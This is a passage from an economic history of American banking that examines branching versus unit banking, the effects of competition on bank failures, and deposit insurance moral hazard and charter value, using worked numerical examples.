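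Advocates of branching tend to leave out the case in the last row of the table. A loss of 25 in the wheat town is enough to make the whole branching bank fail, so the dairy town loses its bank too, even though its own farmers have paid their debts. Under unit banking, the dairy town would have kept its bank.

The owners can also offset the extra safety by holding less capital. If they decide that a bank operating in two towns needs only 12 in capital instead of 20, the original loss of 15 would make it insolvent.

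### Safer states, weaker branching banks

Studies of the Depression that compare whole states mostly fit the example. David Wheelock and Kris Mitchener separately found lower failure rates in states that allowed branching. Richard Grossman compared 25 countries and found that those with large branch networks were less likely to have a banking crisis.

But studies that follow individual banks find the opposite. Charles Calomiris and Joseph Mason found that, among Federal Reserve members, banks with branches tended to fail sooner than unit banks. Mark Carlson got a similar result for state banks in three states where branching was common. He found that the branching banks had held less cash because their deposit base was wider, and had not made their lending any safer, which worked badly once the whole country was in trouble.

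Carlson and Mitchener argue that both sets of findings are right, because branches changed the banks around them. A branch was cheaper to run than a separate bank, since the head office could do some of the work. Some states also required less capital to open a branch than to found a bank. Branches could therefore open in towns that could not support a second bank. In 1931, nearly half of all branches outside their bank's home city were in places with fewer than 2,500 people. A local bank that had relied on high interest rates and little competition would then stop making money. Its owners could sell it, or pay off the depositors and close.

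An example with invented numbers shows how this could produce both results. Suppose a unit-banking state has 80 sound banks and 20 weak ones when a depression begins. If 5 percent of the sound banks and half of the weak ones fail, the state loses 14 banks out of 100. In a branching state, the 20 weak banks have already gone before the depression, leaving 60 sound unit banks and 20 branching banks. If 5 percent of the unit banks and 10 percent of the branching banks fail, the state loses five banks out of 80, or about 6 percent. The branching banks fail at twice the rate of the unit banks around them, but the state's overall failure rate is still less than half that of the unit-banking state.

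This is hard to test because branching brings competition and diversification at the same time. Carlson and Mitchener got around the problem by looking only at national banks, which faced competition from branches but gained little diversification. State-chartered banks had opened most of the branches in the 1920s. In 1925, the nearly 8,000 national banks outside California had a total of 18 branches beyond their home cities. The McFadden Act of 1927 then let national banks open full branches, but only in the home city, only if the state allowed branching, and not in cities of fewer than 25,000 people.

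They measured branching as the share of all banking offices that were branches, and asked what happened to national banks in states where that share was 0.1 higher, for example 15 branches in every 100 offices instead of 5.

| National banks | Years | With a branch share higher by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary closures | 1923–30 | About 50 percent more |
| Mergers | 1923–30 | A similar increase |
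| New banks | 1923–30 | No clear change |
| Failures | 1927–30 | 35 percent fewer |
| Failures, leaving out California | 1927–30 | About 60 percent fewer |

The failure results use a measure that counts only the branches of state banks, and they control for bank size and for how many businesses and farms failed in each state.

Profits fit this argument. In 1926 national banks in states with more branching were, if anything, more profitable than those elsewhere, but by 1929 they were clearly less profitable. Small banks lost the most. The decline is also some evidence against the unit bankers' warning about monopoly. States with more branching ended up with fewer banks per person and more of their deposits in the four largest banks, but the remaining banks do not seem to have been able to charge more.

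The evidence that competition removed weak banks is fairly strong, since the closures, the falling profits and the later drop in failures all happened in the expected order. The evidence that diversification did not help is much weaker. Carlson and Mitchener found no sign that national banks with branches reduced bank failures in a state, but these branches were so few, and so many were in the same city as the head office, that a real benefit would have been hard to detect. They say the results do not settle the question for state banks. The data also stop in 1930, before the worst years of the Depression.

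Bank of America does seem to have gained from being spread out across California, because it could move cash from towns that had plenty to towns that were short. Quincy (2023), in *Loans for the "Little Fellow"*, finds that the bank's credit growth from 1929 to 1933 was 49 percent higher than at competing banking offices. This benefit was in cash and lending, at a single bank much bigger than most branching banks of the time.

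Carlson and Mitchener (2009), in *Branch Banking as a Device for Discipline*, studied the accounts of individual California banks. They found that small banks changed how they operated after a big branching bank came to town, in ways that suggest they became more efficient. Unit banks that had faced this competition were more likely to survive the Depression than those that had not. Branches therefore seem to have improved some unit banks as well as driving out the worst.

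This seems to contradict the evidence from towns near the 6,000 line, where banks that faced easier entry failed more often. The most likely explanation is that in the 1920s, in states that allowed branching, a weak bank had a better chance of finding a buyer. In the 1880s, a national bank in another town could not buy it and keep its office open as a branch, so a struggling banker who faced a new competitor could either lend more aggressively and hope to recover, or give up the business with no obvious buyer. The two studies also count failures over different periods. The study of the 6,000 line counts every failure in the ten years after a census, while Carlson and Mitchener count failures only from 1927, when they think most of the weeding-out of weak banks was over.

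### What competition does to a population of banks

Organizational ecologists have studied similar questions. Much of their work uses the idea of density dependence, which is that the rates at which organizations of a given kind are founded and fail depend on how many already exist.

James Ranger-Moore, Jane Banaszak-Holl and Michael Hannan tested this in 1991 on two regulated industries, banks in Manhattan from 1791 to 1980 and American life insurance companies from 1759 to 1937. They found the pattern even though officials handed out charters, which might have hidden it. When there were few banks, each additional one was followed by more foundings, presumably because the public and the legislature were getting used to banks. Once there were many, each additional one was followed by fewer foundings, as banks competed for the same customers. The bank result covers foundings in one very unusual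 city, and it is only limited evidence about which banks survived.

In a 1996 study of Illinois banks from 1900 to 1993, William Barnett and Morten Hansen found that a bank was less likely to fail if it had recently faced strong competition, but more likely to fail if it had faced that competition in the distant past. Illinois allowed only single-office banks for most of that period, so nearly all the competition was between small local banks. Barnett and Hansen argue that a bank under pressure learns to do things better, which forces its rivals to improve too, but that old lessons can stop being useful and be hard to drop. Barnett, Henrich Greve and Douglas Park had earlier found that surviving competition was associated with better later performance at Illinois's single-office banks but not at those with branches.

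The Illinois results agree quite well with those from California, where unit banks became hardier after a branching competitor arrived. In both states, however, the banks that survived hard competition may have been better banks to begin with. Barnett and Hansen try to separate this selection effect from learning in their statistics, but Illinois banks were not randomly assigned to face competition.

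Local ties also protected unit banks. In *Community Context and Founding Processes of Banking Organizations*, Freeman and Audia studied where new unit banks and branches opened between 1976 and 1988. The number of new unit banks rose and fell with demand for banking in cities, but depended much less on demand in rural places. They attributed this to rural founders whom everybody already knew and trusted. They found no such protection for independent shops. The unit bankers of the 1920s may therefore have had a point about local knowledge, even if they were also protecting their profits.

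### Removing the limits

Starting in the 1970s, the states gradually removed two sets of limits, one on branches within a state and the other on bank ownership across state lines. Under a 1956 federal law, a holding company could not buy a bank in another state unless that state expressly allowed it.

Maine was the first state to let out-of-state companies buy its banks, in 1975, provided the buyer's home state gave Maine's companies the same right. For years no other state took up the offer. New York passed a similar law in 1982, and Massachusetts let in banks from the rest of New England. Regional pacts followed, and by the late 1980s most states admitted at least some out-of-state banks. The thrift crisis also helped interstate banking spread, because banks got permission to buy failed thrifts in other states.

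In 1994 Congress passed the Riegle-Neal Act, which opened the way to nationwide branching. Large banks lobbied hard for it, while independent bankers and state bank supervisors lobbied against it. Hugh McColl, who ran NationsBank, thought his side won because holding companies based in cities surrounded by countryside had customers in many congressional districts and so could collect more votes.

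In *The Finance-Growth Nexus* (1996), Jith Jayaratne and Philip Strahan used the staggered dates to compare each state before and after it relaxed its limits on branches, with other states as a control. Income per person grew about 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points a year faster afterwards. They found no matching rise in lending, but fewer loans went bad. They later found that loan losses and operating costs fell sharply after a state allowed statewide branching, largely because well-run banks took business from badly run ones.

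An extra percentage point of growth a year is a very large effect for a change in banking law, and it may be overstated. States chose when to deregulate, and if they tended to do it in a slump, some of the faster growth afterwards was just recovery. The fall in loan losses is more plausibly an effect of branching, partly because it fits what happened in the 1920s, though loan losses also fall in a recovery.

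### When a failing bank counts as a merger

Jeon and Miller tracked new charters, failures and mergers in every state through the 1980s and 1990s. When a state relaxed its limits on branching within its borders, new charters and mergers increased, but failures showed no clear change. Admitting out-of-state banks had little effect on charters, failures or mergers, except that mergers rose once the Riegle-Neal Act took effect.

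Earlier studies of the same period, which they summarize, don't show unit banking to be especially dangerous either. Amos compared failures across states from 1982 to 1988 and found more of them in states that depended on oil and gas and in states with unstable economies. Branching rules made no significant difference. Cebula extended the period to 1992 and found the fewest failures in states that allowed limited branching, which doesn't fit either side of the old argument very well.

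It is hard to know how much weight to give these failure rates, because branching rules also affect what gets recorded as a failure. Suppose two banks are equally weak but still barely solvent, one in a state that allows branching and the other in a unit-banking state. In the first state, a bank from the next county buys the weak bank and keeps its office open as a branch, and this is recorded as a merger. In the second, the same buyer could not use the office, so it makes no offer. The weak bank gets worse, the authorities close it a year later, and this is recorded as a failure. A comparison of failure rates would make it look as if branching had kept the first bank sound, when it was as weak as the second.

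Regulators add to the problem because they often look for a buyer before they have to close a failing bank. Jeon and Miller think this has raised the number of mergers and lowered the number of failures. They also found that a rise in failures tended to come before a rise in mergers, perhaps because owners of other weak banks saw the failures and looked for a buyer while they still had something to sell.

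Carlson and Mitchener checked for this for the 1920s. As a rough measure of how easy it was to find a buyer, they used the share of disappearing national banks in each state that had merged. It had no significant relationship with the number of failures, which makes the problem less of a concern for their result. The problem remains for the later period and for the long Illinois records. To solve it, a researcher would need to know which of the merged banks would otherwise have failed.

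Depositors, though, fare better in a merger than in a failure. If the owners sell while the bank is still solvent, nobody loses a deposit and no insurer has to pay. A law that leads owners to sell banks that would otherwise have failed later does some good even if it doesn't make any banker more careful.

### New banks after a takeover

While thousands of banks merged into larger ones, people kept founding new banks, often in the same cities. This side effect of the merger wave surprised some observers.

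One plausible reason is that a large bank that takes over a small one may lose interest in small borrowers, or take away the local loan officer's power to decide on loans, and some of those borrowers will want another bank. Another is that takeovers tend to put experienced bankers out of work. These bankers know the town and the regulations, and their old clients may follow them.

Allen Berger, Seth Bonime, Lawrence Goldberg and Lawrence White estimated the size of the effect in *The Dynamics of Market Entry* (2004). They found that mergers and acquisitions made new banks more likely to open in the same market, and accounted for more than 20 percent of entry in metropolitan markets and more than 10 percent in rural ones. Seelig and Critchfield had concluded in 1999 that mergers discouraged new banks. But William Keeton, who criticized the methods on both sides and tried to improve on them,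 also found that new banks opened after mergers, as did Jeon and Miller.

Marquis and Lounsbury asked whether it matters who buys a local bank. They followed 379 metropolitan areas from 1994 to 2002 and counted 1,939 takeovers of smaller local banks. Out-of-town banks made 1,195 of these, and other local banks made 744. Founders opened 1,136 new banks in those areas over the same period. The number of foundings rose from fewer than 50 in 1994 to more than 200 in 1999, then fell to about 100 a year in 2001 and 2002.

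Each takeover by an out-of-town bank in the previous two years was associated with about 9 percent more bank foundings, and each takeover by a local bank with about 5 percent more. These figures control for population growth, income and the number of existing banks, which matters because growing cities tend to attract both takeovers by big banks and new foundings. Marquis and Lounsbury argue that the difference reflects resistance by local bankers and their customers, who objected to distant owners and started new banks to keep decisions in town. One newspaper advertisement of the period told people not to "give your money to strangers".

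Both kinds of takeover were clearly followed by more foundings, but the evidence that out-of-town buyers provoked more foundings than local buyers did is thinner than Marquis and Lounsbury suggest. The statistical test they cite for the difference has two degrees of freedom, as one would expect from a test of whether both effects are zero, while a test of whether the effects differ would have one. In a rough calculation from their published figures, treating the two estimates as independent, the effects differ by about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance.

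The idea that bankers themselves were the link between takeovers and new banks has better support. Out-of-town takeovers were followed by the most new banks in cities where many people already worked in banking, while takeovers by local banks showed no such pattern. But this result only just passes the usual test of statistical significance, and it relies on a crude measure of the number of bankers, the total staff of publicly traded banks headquartered in the city.

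Founders responded with about six new banks for every ten takeovers, although a new bank is usually much smaller than the one taken over. After the financial crisis, banks kept merging, but hardly anyone founded a new one. To start a bank, a banker who has lost a job to a merger still needs a charter, investors and a reasonable chance of making money.

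## How a guarantee changes what a bank's owners want

Banks took risks long before anybody insured their deposits, as the bankers near the 6,000 line did. Deposit insurance gives banks another reason to take risks, called moral hazard, and a worked example shows how strong it can be.

### A bad investment that pays the owners more

A hypothetical bank has 100 of assets and 95 of deposits, all insured. To keep the arithmetic simple, the insurance is free and the deposits earn no interest. The owners can choose between safe loans, which will pay back 100 for certain, and risky loans, which are equally likely to pay back 120 or 70, an average of 95.

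| | Safe loans | Risky loans, good result | Risky loans, bad result | Risky loans, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans pay back | 100 | 120 | 70 | 95 |
| Depositors receive | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Owners receive | 5 | 25 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Insurer pays | 0 | 0 | 25 | 12.5 |

The risky loans are the worse investment because they lose 5 on average, but the owners expect 12.5 from them and only 5 from the safe loans. The owners keep everything above 95 if the risky loans do well, but if the loans do badly, they lose only their own 5 and the insurer has to pay 25. On average the insurer loses 12.5, of which 7.5 goes to the owners as extra profit and 5 is wasted.

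Limited liability is only part of the explanation, because owners of ordinary companies can also walk away from debts that the company can't pay. The other part is how lenders react. Suppose the deposits are uninsured and the depositors can see which loans the bank will make. If it chose the risky loans, depositors would have to demand 120 to get back 95 on average, because half the time they would receive only 70. The owners would then be left with nothing even if the loans did well. With the safe loans the owners keep 5, so they choose those.

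Depositors hand over their money first, and the owners can switch to riskier loans afterwards. Calomiris and Jaremski (2016), in *Deposit Insurance*, describe a theory of how uninsured deposits discourage this. Depositors can withdraw at any time, and the bank pays them in the order they arrive. Those who notice trouble early get all their money out, so depositors have a reason to watch the bank, and the banker knows they are watching. Insurance removes the reason to watch, along with the reason to run on a sound bank.

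More capital would also change the owners' choice. If the bank had 80 of deposits and 20 of capital, the owners would expect 20 from either set of loans, and with any more capital they would prefer the safe ones. Vaughan and Wheelock (2002), in *Deposit Insurance Reform*, compare capital to the deductible on a car insurance policy, the part of each accident's cost that the driver pays. This bank's capital of 5 is too small a deductible to make its owners choose the safe loans.

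### The guarantee as an option

A put option is the right to sell something at a fixed price, whatever it is worth at the time. Deposit insurance gives a bank's owners much the same right. If the assets are worth 70, the insurer takes over both the assets and the 95 of deposits, as if it had bought the assets for 95. If the assets are worth more than 95, the owners keep them.

Merton (1977), in *An analytic derivation of the cost of deposit insurance and loan guarantees*, used this likeness to put a price on the guarantee. Fischer Black and Myron Scholes had published a formula for valuing options in 1973, and with a bank's figures in it the formula becomes:

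G = D × N(−d₂) − A × N(−d₁)

d₁ = [ln(A/D) + σ²T/2] / (σ√T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

- G is the value of the guarantee, which is also what it costs the insurer to provide.
- A is the value of the bank's assets today.
- D is the present value of the insured deposits.
- T is the time in years until the insurer checks the bank and closes it if it is insolvent.
- σ is the volatility of the assets, meaning the standard deviation of their percentage change in value over a year.
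- N(x) is the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below x.

Roughly, the first term is what the insurer pays out if the bank fails, and the second is what it recovers from the bank's assets, both adjusted for how likely failure is.

With assets of 100, deposits of 95, one year to go and volatility of 10 percent, d₁ is 0.563 and d₂ is 0.463. N(−d₂) is then 0.322 and N(−d₁) is 0.287. The guarantee is worth 95 × 0.322 − 100 × 0.287, or about 1.9.

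| Volatility of the assets | Guarantee with deposits of 95 | Guarantee with deposits of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.4 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 5.5 | 3.6 |

Doubling the volatility from 10 to 20 percent nearly triples the value of the guarantee for a bank with deposits of 95. If the insurance is free, the owners' stake is worth the assets minus the deposits plus the guarantee, so it rises from 6.9 to 10.5. Here the riskier assets are still worth 100, so the owners gain exactly what the insurer loses.

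A shorter guarantee is also worth less. At 10 percent volatility, a guarantee lasting three months instead of a year is worth only 0.4, so an insurer gives away less if it checks banks often and closes insolvent ones promptly.

Most banks are much safer than the ones in the table. *Banks with Something to Lose* (Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan, 1996) studied a sample of large bank holding companies whose capital averaged 6 percent of assets and whose share volatility averaged 33 percent. Together these figures imply an asset volatility of only 2 or 3 percent. At 3 percent, with deposits of 95, the guarantee is worth about 0.05. The subsidy is therefore tiny for an ordinary bank in an ordinary year, but becomes large when a bank has little capital or takes big risks.

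The formula probably understates the danger for banks that look safe. It assumes that asset values can rise about as freely as they fall, but a borrower never pays back more than the loan and the interest. A bank's loans can earn small, steady profits for years and then lose a great deal at once. Economists still use the method, and the Kansas City Fed's *A Method for Estimating the Price of Stablecoin Insurance* applies it to digital tokens.

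### What a flat premium does

Banks pay for real deposit insurance, but the charge does little to discourage risk if every bank pays the same rate. Suppose the insurer charges every bank in the 95 column 1.9, which is what the guarantee is worth to a bank with 10 percent volatility. If that bank's owners then move to assets with 20 percent volatility, the guarantee becomes worth 5.5 and the premium stays at 1.9, so they gain 3.6. A bank with 5 percent volatility pays 1.9 for a guarantee worth 0.4, so it too would gain by taking more risk.

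When premiums don't depend on what a bank's failure is likely to cost the insurer, the bank has a reason to take more risk and to replace capital with insured deposits. Unless regulators prevent this, more banks will fail. Wheelock and Wilson (1994), in *Can Deposit Insurance Increase the Risk of Bank Failure?*, credit this result to Merton and to a 1978 paper by John Kareken and Neil Wallace.

Vaughan and Wheelock explain the same thing through the costs that a banker normally weighs against the extra profit from a risk: higher interest for depositors, a higher insurance premium, and the owners' losses if the risk goes wrong. Insured depositors don't ask for higher interest, and a flat premium doesn't rise with risk. That leaves only the owners' losses, which can't exceed the bank's capital.

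A premium that matched the risk would remove the gain. If the bank had to pay 5.5 for the guarantee at 20 percent volatility, the owners' stake after the premium would be worth 5 whichever assets they chose. But the insurer would need to know the volatility and notice when it changed. Ronn and Verma (1986), in *Pricing Risk-Adjusted Deposit Insurance*, proposed estimating it from share prices. A bank's shares are a kind of option on its assets, so the insurer can work out the value and volatility of the assets from the price and volatility of the shares. This method doesn't work for the many small banks whose shares don't trade.

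An insurer can charge for risk and still charge far too little, as an early private insurer in Kansas did. National banks there, barred from the state's own scheme, set up an insurance company in 1909. According to *Kansas' Experiment with Private Deposit Insurance* (Davison and Ramirez, 2021), it charged 50 cents a year per $1,000 of deposits up to the size of a bank's capital, and $1 per $1,000 on the rest. At those rates, a bank with 100 of assets that cut its capital from 10 to 5 would have paid less than 0.01 more a year, while the value of its guarantee would have risen by 1.2, assuming 10 percent asset volatility.

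Davison and Ramirez found that smaller national banks that joined had capital ratios 12 to 18 percent lower as a result, but found no such effect among larger members. Members were no more likely to fail in later years. But the company stopped guaranteeing deposits in 1922, before the worst of the farm crisis, so we can't tell much from this about whether its prices were high enough to cover its risks.

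### What the owners lose with the charter

The discussion so far has assumed that owners can lose only their capital. The owners of a bank that expects good profits for years to come would also lose those profits if the authorities closed it. A bank's charter value, which many economists call franchise value, is the value today of these future profits beyond what the owners could earn by investing elsewhere.

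Let the charter be worth C. With the safe loans, the owners end up with 5 + C. With the risky loans, they keep the charter only half the time, so they expect 12.5 + C/2. The safe loans are better for the owners if C is greater than 15.

| Charter value | Owners' expected total, safe loans | Owners' expected total, risky loans | Better for the owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 12.5 | Risky |
| 10 | 15 | 17.5 | Risky |
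| 15 | 20 | 20 | No difference |
| 20 | 25 | 22.5 | Safe |

Suppose the only bank in a town earns an extra profit of 1 a year because it has no competitor, and expects to do so indefinitely. At a discount rate of 5 percent, its charter is worth 1/0.05, or 20, and the owners choose the safe loans. Then a second bank opens and the extra profit falls to 0.5 a year. The charter is now worth 10 and the owners choose the risky loans, although the insurance, the premium and the two sets of loans have not changed.

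Capital and charter value are substitutes in this example. The owners choose safety when their sum exceeds 20, so a bank with 12 of capital needs a charter worth more than 8.

How much a charter must be worth to deter a gamble depends on the gamble. If the gamble breaks even on average, the owners' expected gain is the chance of failure times the insurer's loss, and their expected cost is the chance of failure times the charter value. The chance of failure cancels out, so the charter has to be worth more than the insurer would lose if the bank failed. In the example that loss is 25, and a charter worth 15 is enough only because the risky loans are such a poor investment. Charter value should therefore deter small gambles more easily than very large ones.

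The combination of a guarantee and a valuable charter also tends to push banks toward extreme caution or extreme risk. Marcus (1984), in *Deregulation and bank financial policy*, showed that the possible loss of a valuable charter can make a bank extremely cautious, whereas the older theory included only a motive for risk. A little more risk at a safe bank endangers the whole charter and adds hardly anything to the value of the guarantee, but the owners of a bank that will probably fail anyway lose almost nothing by taking more risk.

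All of this assumes that the owners lose the charter when the bank fails. Suppose C is 20, but regulators let half of insolvent banks stay open under the same owners. Owners who make the risky loans then keep the charter three times out of four, so they expect 12.5 + 15, or 27.5, against 25 from the safe loans. The charter is no longer valuable enough to keep them from making the risky loans.

Charter value also moves with interest rates. When rates rise, a bank's old loans and bonds lose value, but its low-interest deposits become more profitable. Charter value can therefore act as a hedge against interest-rate risk (San Francisco Fed, 2024), but only while depositors stay.

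### Why the trouble came in the 1980s

Moral hazard alone can't explain the timing of US bank failures. Banks paid a flat premium for federal deposit insurance from the 1930s, and very few insured banks failed for about 45 years, but nearly 100 a year failed in the 1980s.

Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, argued that insured banks had always had an incentive to take risks, but that charter value had restrained them. Regulators had rationed new charters, states had limited branches, and federal ceilings on deposit interest had kept banks from outbidding each other. These protections weakened as money market funds offered savers a close substitute for deposits in the 1970s and states began to relax their branching limits. The interest ceilings had ended by the mid-1980s. With less future profit to protect, Keeley argued, banks cut their capital and bought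 riskier assets.

To test this, Keeley (1988), an earlier draft with the same title, pooled data on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. Keeley measured charter value by comparing what investors thought a bank was worth with what its books showed:

Q = (market value of the shares + book value of the debts) / book value of the assets

If a bank's shares and debts add up to $520 million and its assets are on the books at $500 million, Q is 1.04 and the charter value is about 4 percent of assets.

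Keeley measured a bank's risk by its capital as a share of assets, at market value, and by the interest rate it paid on large certificates of deposit. Most of these certificates were above the insurance limit, so investors wanted more interest from a bank that might fail. Banks with a higher Q had more capital and paid less interest on the certificates, as the theory predicts.

The result for capital is weaker evidence than it looks, because a higher share price raises both Q and the market value of capital. The two would tend to move together even if bankers never changed their behaviour. The result for interest rates doesn't have that problem, but lenders would see a profitable bank as safer whatever its owners intended. The timing fits Keeley's account, but oil and farming also slumped in the 1980s, and bank failures were concentrated in the states that depended on those industries.

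### Later tests

Demsetz and colleagues repeated the exercise for 1986–94 with more than 100 bank holding companies. They measured risk by the volatility of a company's shares, which reflects both its assets and its capital. They measured Q at the start of each year, so that it preceded the risk it was supposed to explain, and controlled for size and for income growth in the states where each company operated.

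| | Effect of 1 percentage point more charter value, all comparisons | The same, comparing each company only with itself over time |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility of the shares | 3.6% lower | 2.9% lower |
| Capital ratio | 1.2% higher | 0.6% higher |
| Concentration of lending in a few types of loan | 0.5% lower | 0.5% lower |
| Loans as a share of assets | No clear change | No clear change |
| Volatility of the shares, with capital held constant | 2.9% lower | 2.7% lower |

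A company whose charter value was 5 percent of its assets had shares about 18 percent less volatile than those of a similar company with no charter value. Most of the effect remains when capital is held constant, so companies with more charter value seem to have held safer assets as well as more capital. They spread their lending over more types of loan but did not lend less.

Demsetz and colleagues also split the risk into the part a company shared with other banks and the part that was its own. They found that charter value reduced both parts by about the same amount. They had thought it might do less to limit the shared part, since the government is more likely to help when many banks are in trouble together.

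In the same study, charter value averaged only 2 percent of assets, and the highest value in the sample was 22 percent. By the reasoning above, a charter worth 2 percent of assets deters only gambles that would leave the insurer with a small loss, whereas the three failures of 2026 described earlier cost the insurer about a third of each bank's assets. At these levels, something else must have kept most bankers from taking very large risks. Charter value had already fallen by the period of the study, so it may have deterred more risk-taking in earlier decades.

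Gan (2004), in *Banking market structure and financial stability*, pointed out two problems with tests of this kind. The guarantee raises the value of a bank's shares, so a high Q can reflect a valuable subsidy as well as a valuable charter. Share prices also usually become more volatile when they fall, which links a low Q to high risk whatever the owners do.

Gan studied 259 Texas thrifts using the state's property crash rather than share prices. Falling oil prices and a change in federal tax law caused the crash, which wiped out the thrifts' current profits. Gan expected thrifts with good prospects to become more cautious and those with poor prospects to gamble.

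Gan first checked that competition reduced profits. She estimated that in 1984 a thrift in a city with four thrifts earned about 1.6 percentage points less on its assets than the only thrift in a city. That is a large gap, although all the factors in the model together explained only 6 percent of the variation in profits.

Gan found that between 1984 and 1987 the thrifts' direct investments in property rose on average from 1.0 to 2.3 percent of assets. Their brokered deposits, which middlemen collect from savers around the country and place with institutions that pay high interest, rose from 4.0 to 7.7 percent. Thrifts in the rest of the country hardly changed on either measure. Among the city thrifts, those with lower predicted profits were more likely to increase their property investments or to fail. The result for brokered deposits was similar but weaker. Rural thrifts, which the crash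 had mostly spared, showed no such pattern.

This is better evidence than a correlation between Q and risk, because the shock came from outside the institutions and hit them all at once. But the evidence comes from one state during a crisis, and the institutions had unusually wide freedom to invest.

But in other tests, the result depends on the years chosen. Gan lists two such studies, by Galloway and colleagues and by Saunders and Wilson. Furlong and Kwan (2005), in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*, followed US banks from 1986 to 2003 and found a clear effect in the earlier years that later faded, even though charter values had risen. They think charter value mattered less because capital was higher and supervision tighter. This fits the worked example, in which a bank with more than 20 of capital would choose the safe loans even if its charter were worthless.

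The effects of branching are harder to reconcile with Keeley's argument. Allowing branching increased competition, which should have lowered charter values and led banks to take more risk. Yet loan losses fell in the states Jayaratne and Strahan studied. Competition doesn't lower every bank's charter value, though, and the well-run banks that gained business may have had more to lose afterwards.

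Not all restrictions protect a bank's charter value. González's *Bank Regulation and Risk-Taking Incentives* compared 251 banks in 36 countries and found that banks under stricter regulation had lower charter values and took more risk. This can be true even if other restrictions protect charter value, because a rule that keeps competitors out of a market raises the profits of the banks already there, while a rule that keeps those banks out of a profitable business lowers them.

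### Managers, examiners and capital rules

Managers make most of a bank's decisions and can lose their jobs and reputations when it fails, but the theory treats the bank as if its owners made every decision.

Suppose the bank in the example has $100 million of assets, and its manager owns 1 percent of the shares. Switching to the risky loans raises the expected value of those shares by $75,000 but brings an even chance of losing the job. If the job is worth over $150,000 more to the manager than the next best one, the manager will stick to the safe loans. A manager who owns half the shares expects to gain $3.75 million from the switch and will probably side with the other owners.

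*Agency Problems and Risk Taking at Banks* (Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan, 1997) examined managers' shareholdings and risk at 367 bank holding companies between 1991 and 1995. The two were related only at companies with low charter value, where owners and managers would be most likely to disagree. Even there, risk was related to whether managers held any shares, not to how many they held. Companies whose managers held none, only about 4 percent of the sample, took less risk than the rest. Most of these companies gave their managers shares within a year, and their risk then went up. Cautious managers therefore don't seem to be much of a safeguard if owners can change how managers are paid.

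Managers can also cause the risk. Gary Gorton and Richard Rosen argued in 1995 that when an industry is in decline, bad managers take big risks to pass themselves off as good ones. This would make banks riskier as their profits fell, as Keeley found, even if the owners didn't want the risk and there was no deposit insurance. The 1997 results fit Keeley's account better, since risk was higher where managers had some stake in the owners' gains, but those results come from a calmer period than the one Gorton and Rosen tried to explain.

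Examiners can forbid risky loans, and capital rules can make owners risk more of their own money. Banks and thrifts in the 1980s had similar guarantees and both lost charter value, but regulators supervised banks more strictly and required more capital from them. Wheelock and Wilson think this is why the banks' problems were milder. Thrifts were also much more exposed to rising interest rates, though, so supervision and capital may not explain all of the difference.

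Calomiris and Jaremski doubt that officials can replace depositors in monitoring banks. Uninsured depositors lose their own money if they misjudge a bank, while an examiner's incentives depend on politics. If a government created the guarantee partly to favour banks or certain borrowers, strict supervision would defeat that purpose. They review evidence from many countries and conclude that deposit insurance has usually made banking systems riskier and that regulation has rarely prevented this.

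Few banks failed in the first decades after federal deposit insurance began in 1934, so a guarantee need not lead quickly to widespread failure. Vaughan and Wheelock credit federal examinations and the limits on new banks, which let existing banks earn high profits and build up capital. Since supervision and protection from competition operated together for most of that period, it's hard to know how well supervision would have worked alone.

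### When banks can choose whether to join

Moral hazard is a change in how banks behave once they have a guarantee. An insurance scheme can fail even without such a change, because of which banks want to join in the first place. This second problem is called adverse selection.

Suppose there are equal numbers of banks with volatilities of 5, 10 and 20 percent, each with deposits of 95. Insuring a bank costs 0.4, 1.9 or 5.5, depending on its group, and 2.6 on average. If every bank has to join, a flat premium of 2.6 covers the insurer's costs. If joining is voluntary, the two safer groups stay out, because the insurance is worth less than 2.6 to them. The insurer is left with the riskiest banks, collecting 2.6 from each and expecting to lose 5.5. It can raise the premium to 5.5, but then it insures only one bank in three, and the other banks would not help pay for a crisis among those it insures.

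Banks rarely sort themselves by risk this neatly. If depositors can't tell which banks are safe, they will want extra interest from all uninsured banks, and a safe bank may join the scheme to avoid paying it. Competition can also lead safe banks to join. Davison and Ramirez found that national banks in Kansas were more likely to buy private insurance if neighbouring banks belonged to the state scheme.

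Still, the basic prediction held in Kansas, where state banks could choose whether to join the deposit insurance scheme. Wheelock and Kumbhakar (1995), in *Which Banks Choose Deposit Insurance?*, found that the banks most inclined to take risks were the most likely to join when the scheme began. A higher failure rate among insured banks doesn't by itself show that riskier banks joined, because moral hazard would also raise the rate. To separate the two effects, researchers have to look at how risky the banks were before they joined and whether their risk-taking changed afterwards.

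Compulsory membership keeps safe banks in the insurance scheme, and in the 1930s Congress required it of all national banks and all members of the Federal Reserve. It doesn't reduce moral hazard, because a bank that pays a flat premium can still gain by taking more risk. It also doesn't control who founds new banks. Calomiris and Jaremski point out that insurance lets incompetent bankers attract deposits that people would never otherwise have trusted them with. Since depositors no longer turn these bankers away, whoever grants charters or insurance has to reject their applications.

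## What state deposit guarantees did before federal insurance

### Guarantees before the Civil War

Between 1829 and 1866, six states ran schemes to repay the creditors of failed banks. New York's Safety Fund was the first. Each member bank contributed half of 1 percent of its capital per year until it had paid 3 percent, and the fund promised to repay the noteholders and depositors of any member that failed. Eleven members failed between 1840 and 1842 and emptied the fund. The legislature then limited the guarantee to banknotes.

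The guarantee schemes that Indiana began in 1834 and Ohio began in 1845 relied mainly on mutual liability. When a member bank failed, the others had to pay its guaranteed debts, with no upper limit. No member of Indiana's scheme failed in about 30 years. A few of Ohio's did, and the surviving members redeemed the failed banks' notes.

Suppose a scheme has ten member banks with $100,000 of capital each, and one fails owing $180,000 more than it owns. Under New York's rules, each surviving bank pays at most $500 a year, so the nine would need 40 years to cover the shortfall. Under unlimited mutual liability, each must pay $20,000, a fifth of its capital. A banker with that much at stake has good reason to find out whether the bank in the next town is lending recklessly. That incentive weakens as the group grows, because with 500 members the same failure would cost each survivor only about $360.

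Members also needed a way to stop a reckless bank once they had found it. In Indiana and Ohio, they sent representatives to a board that could inspect any member, restrict its business and close it. In New York, state commissioners inspected the banks, and bankers had little to gain by reporting a neighbouring bank they suspected.

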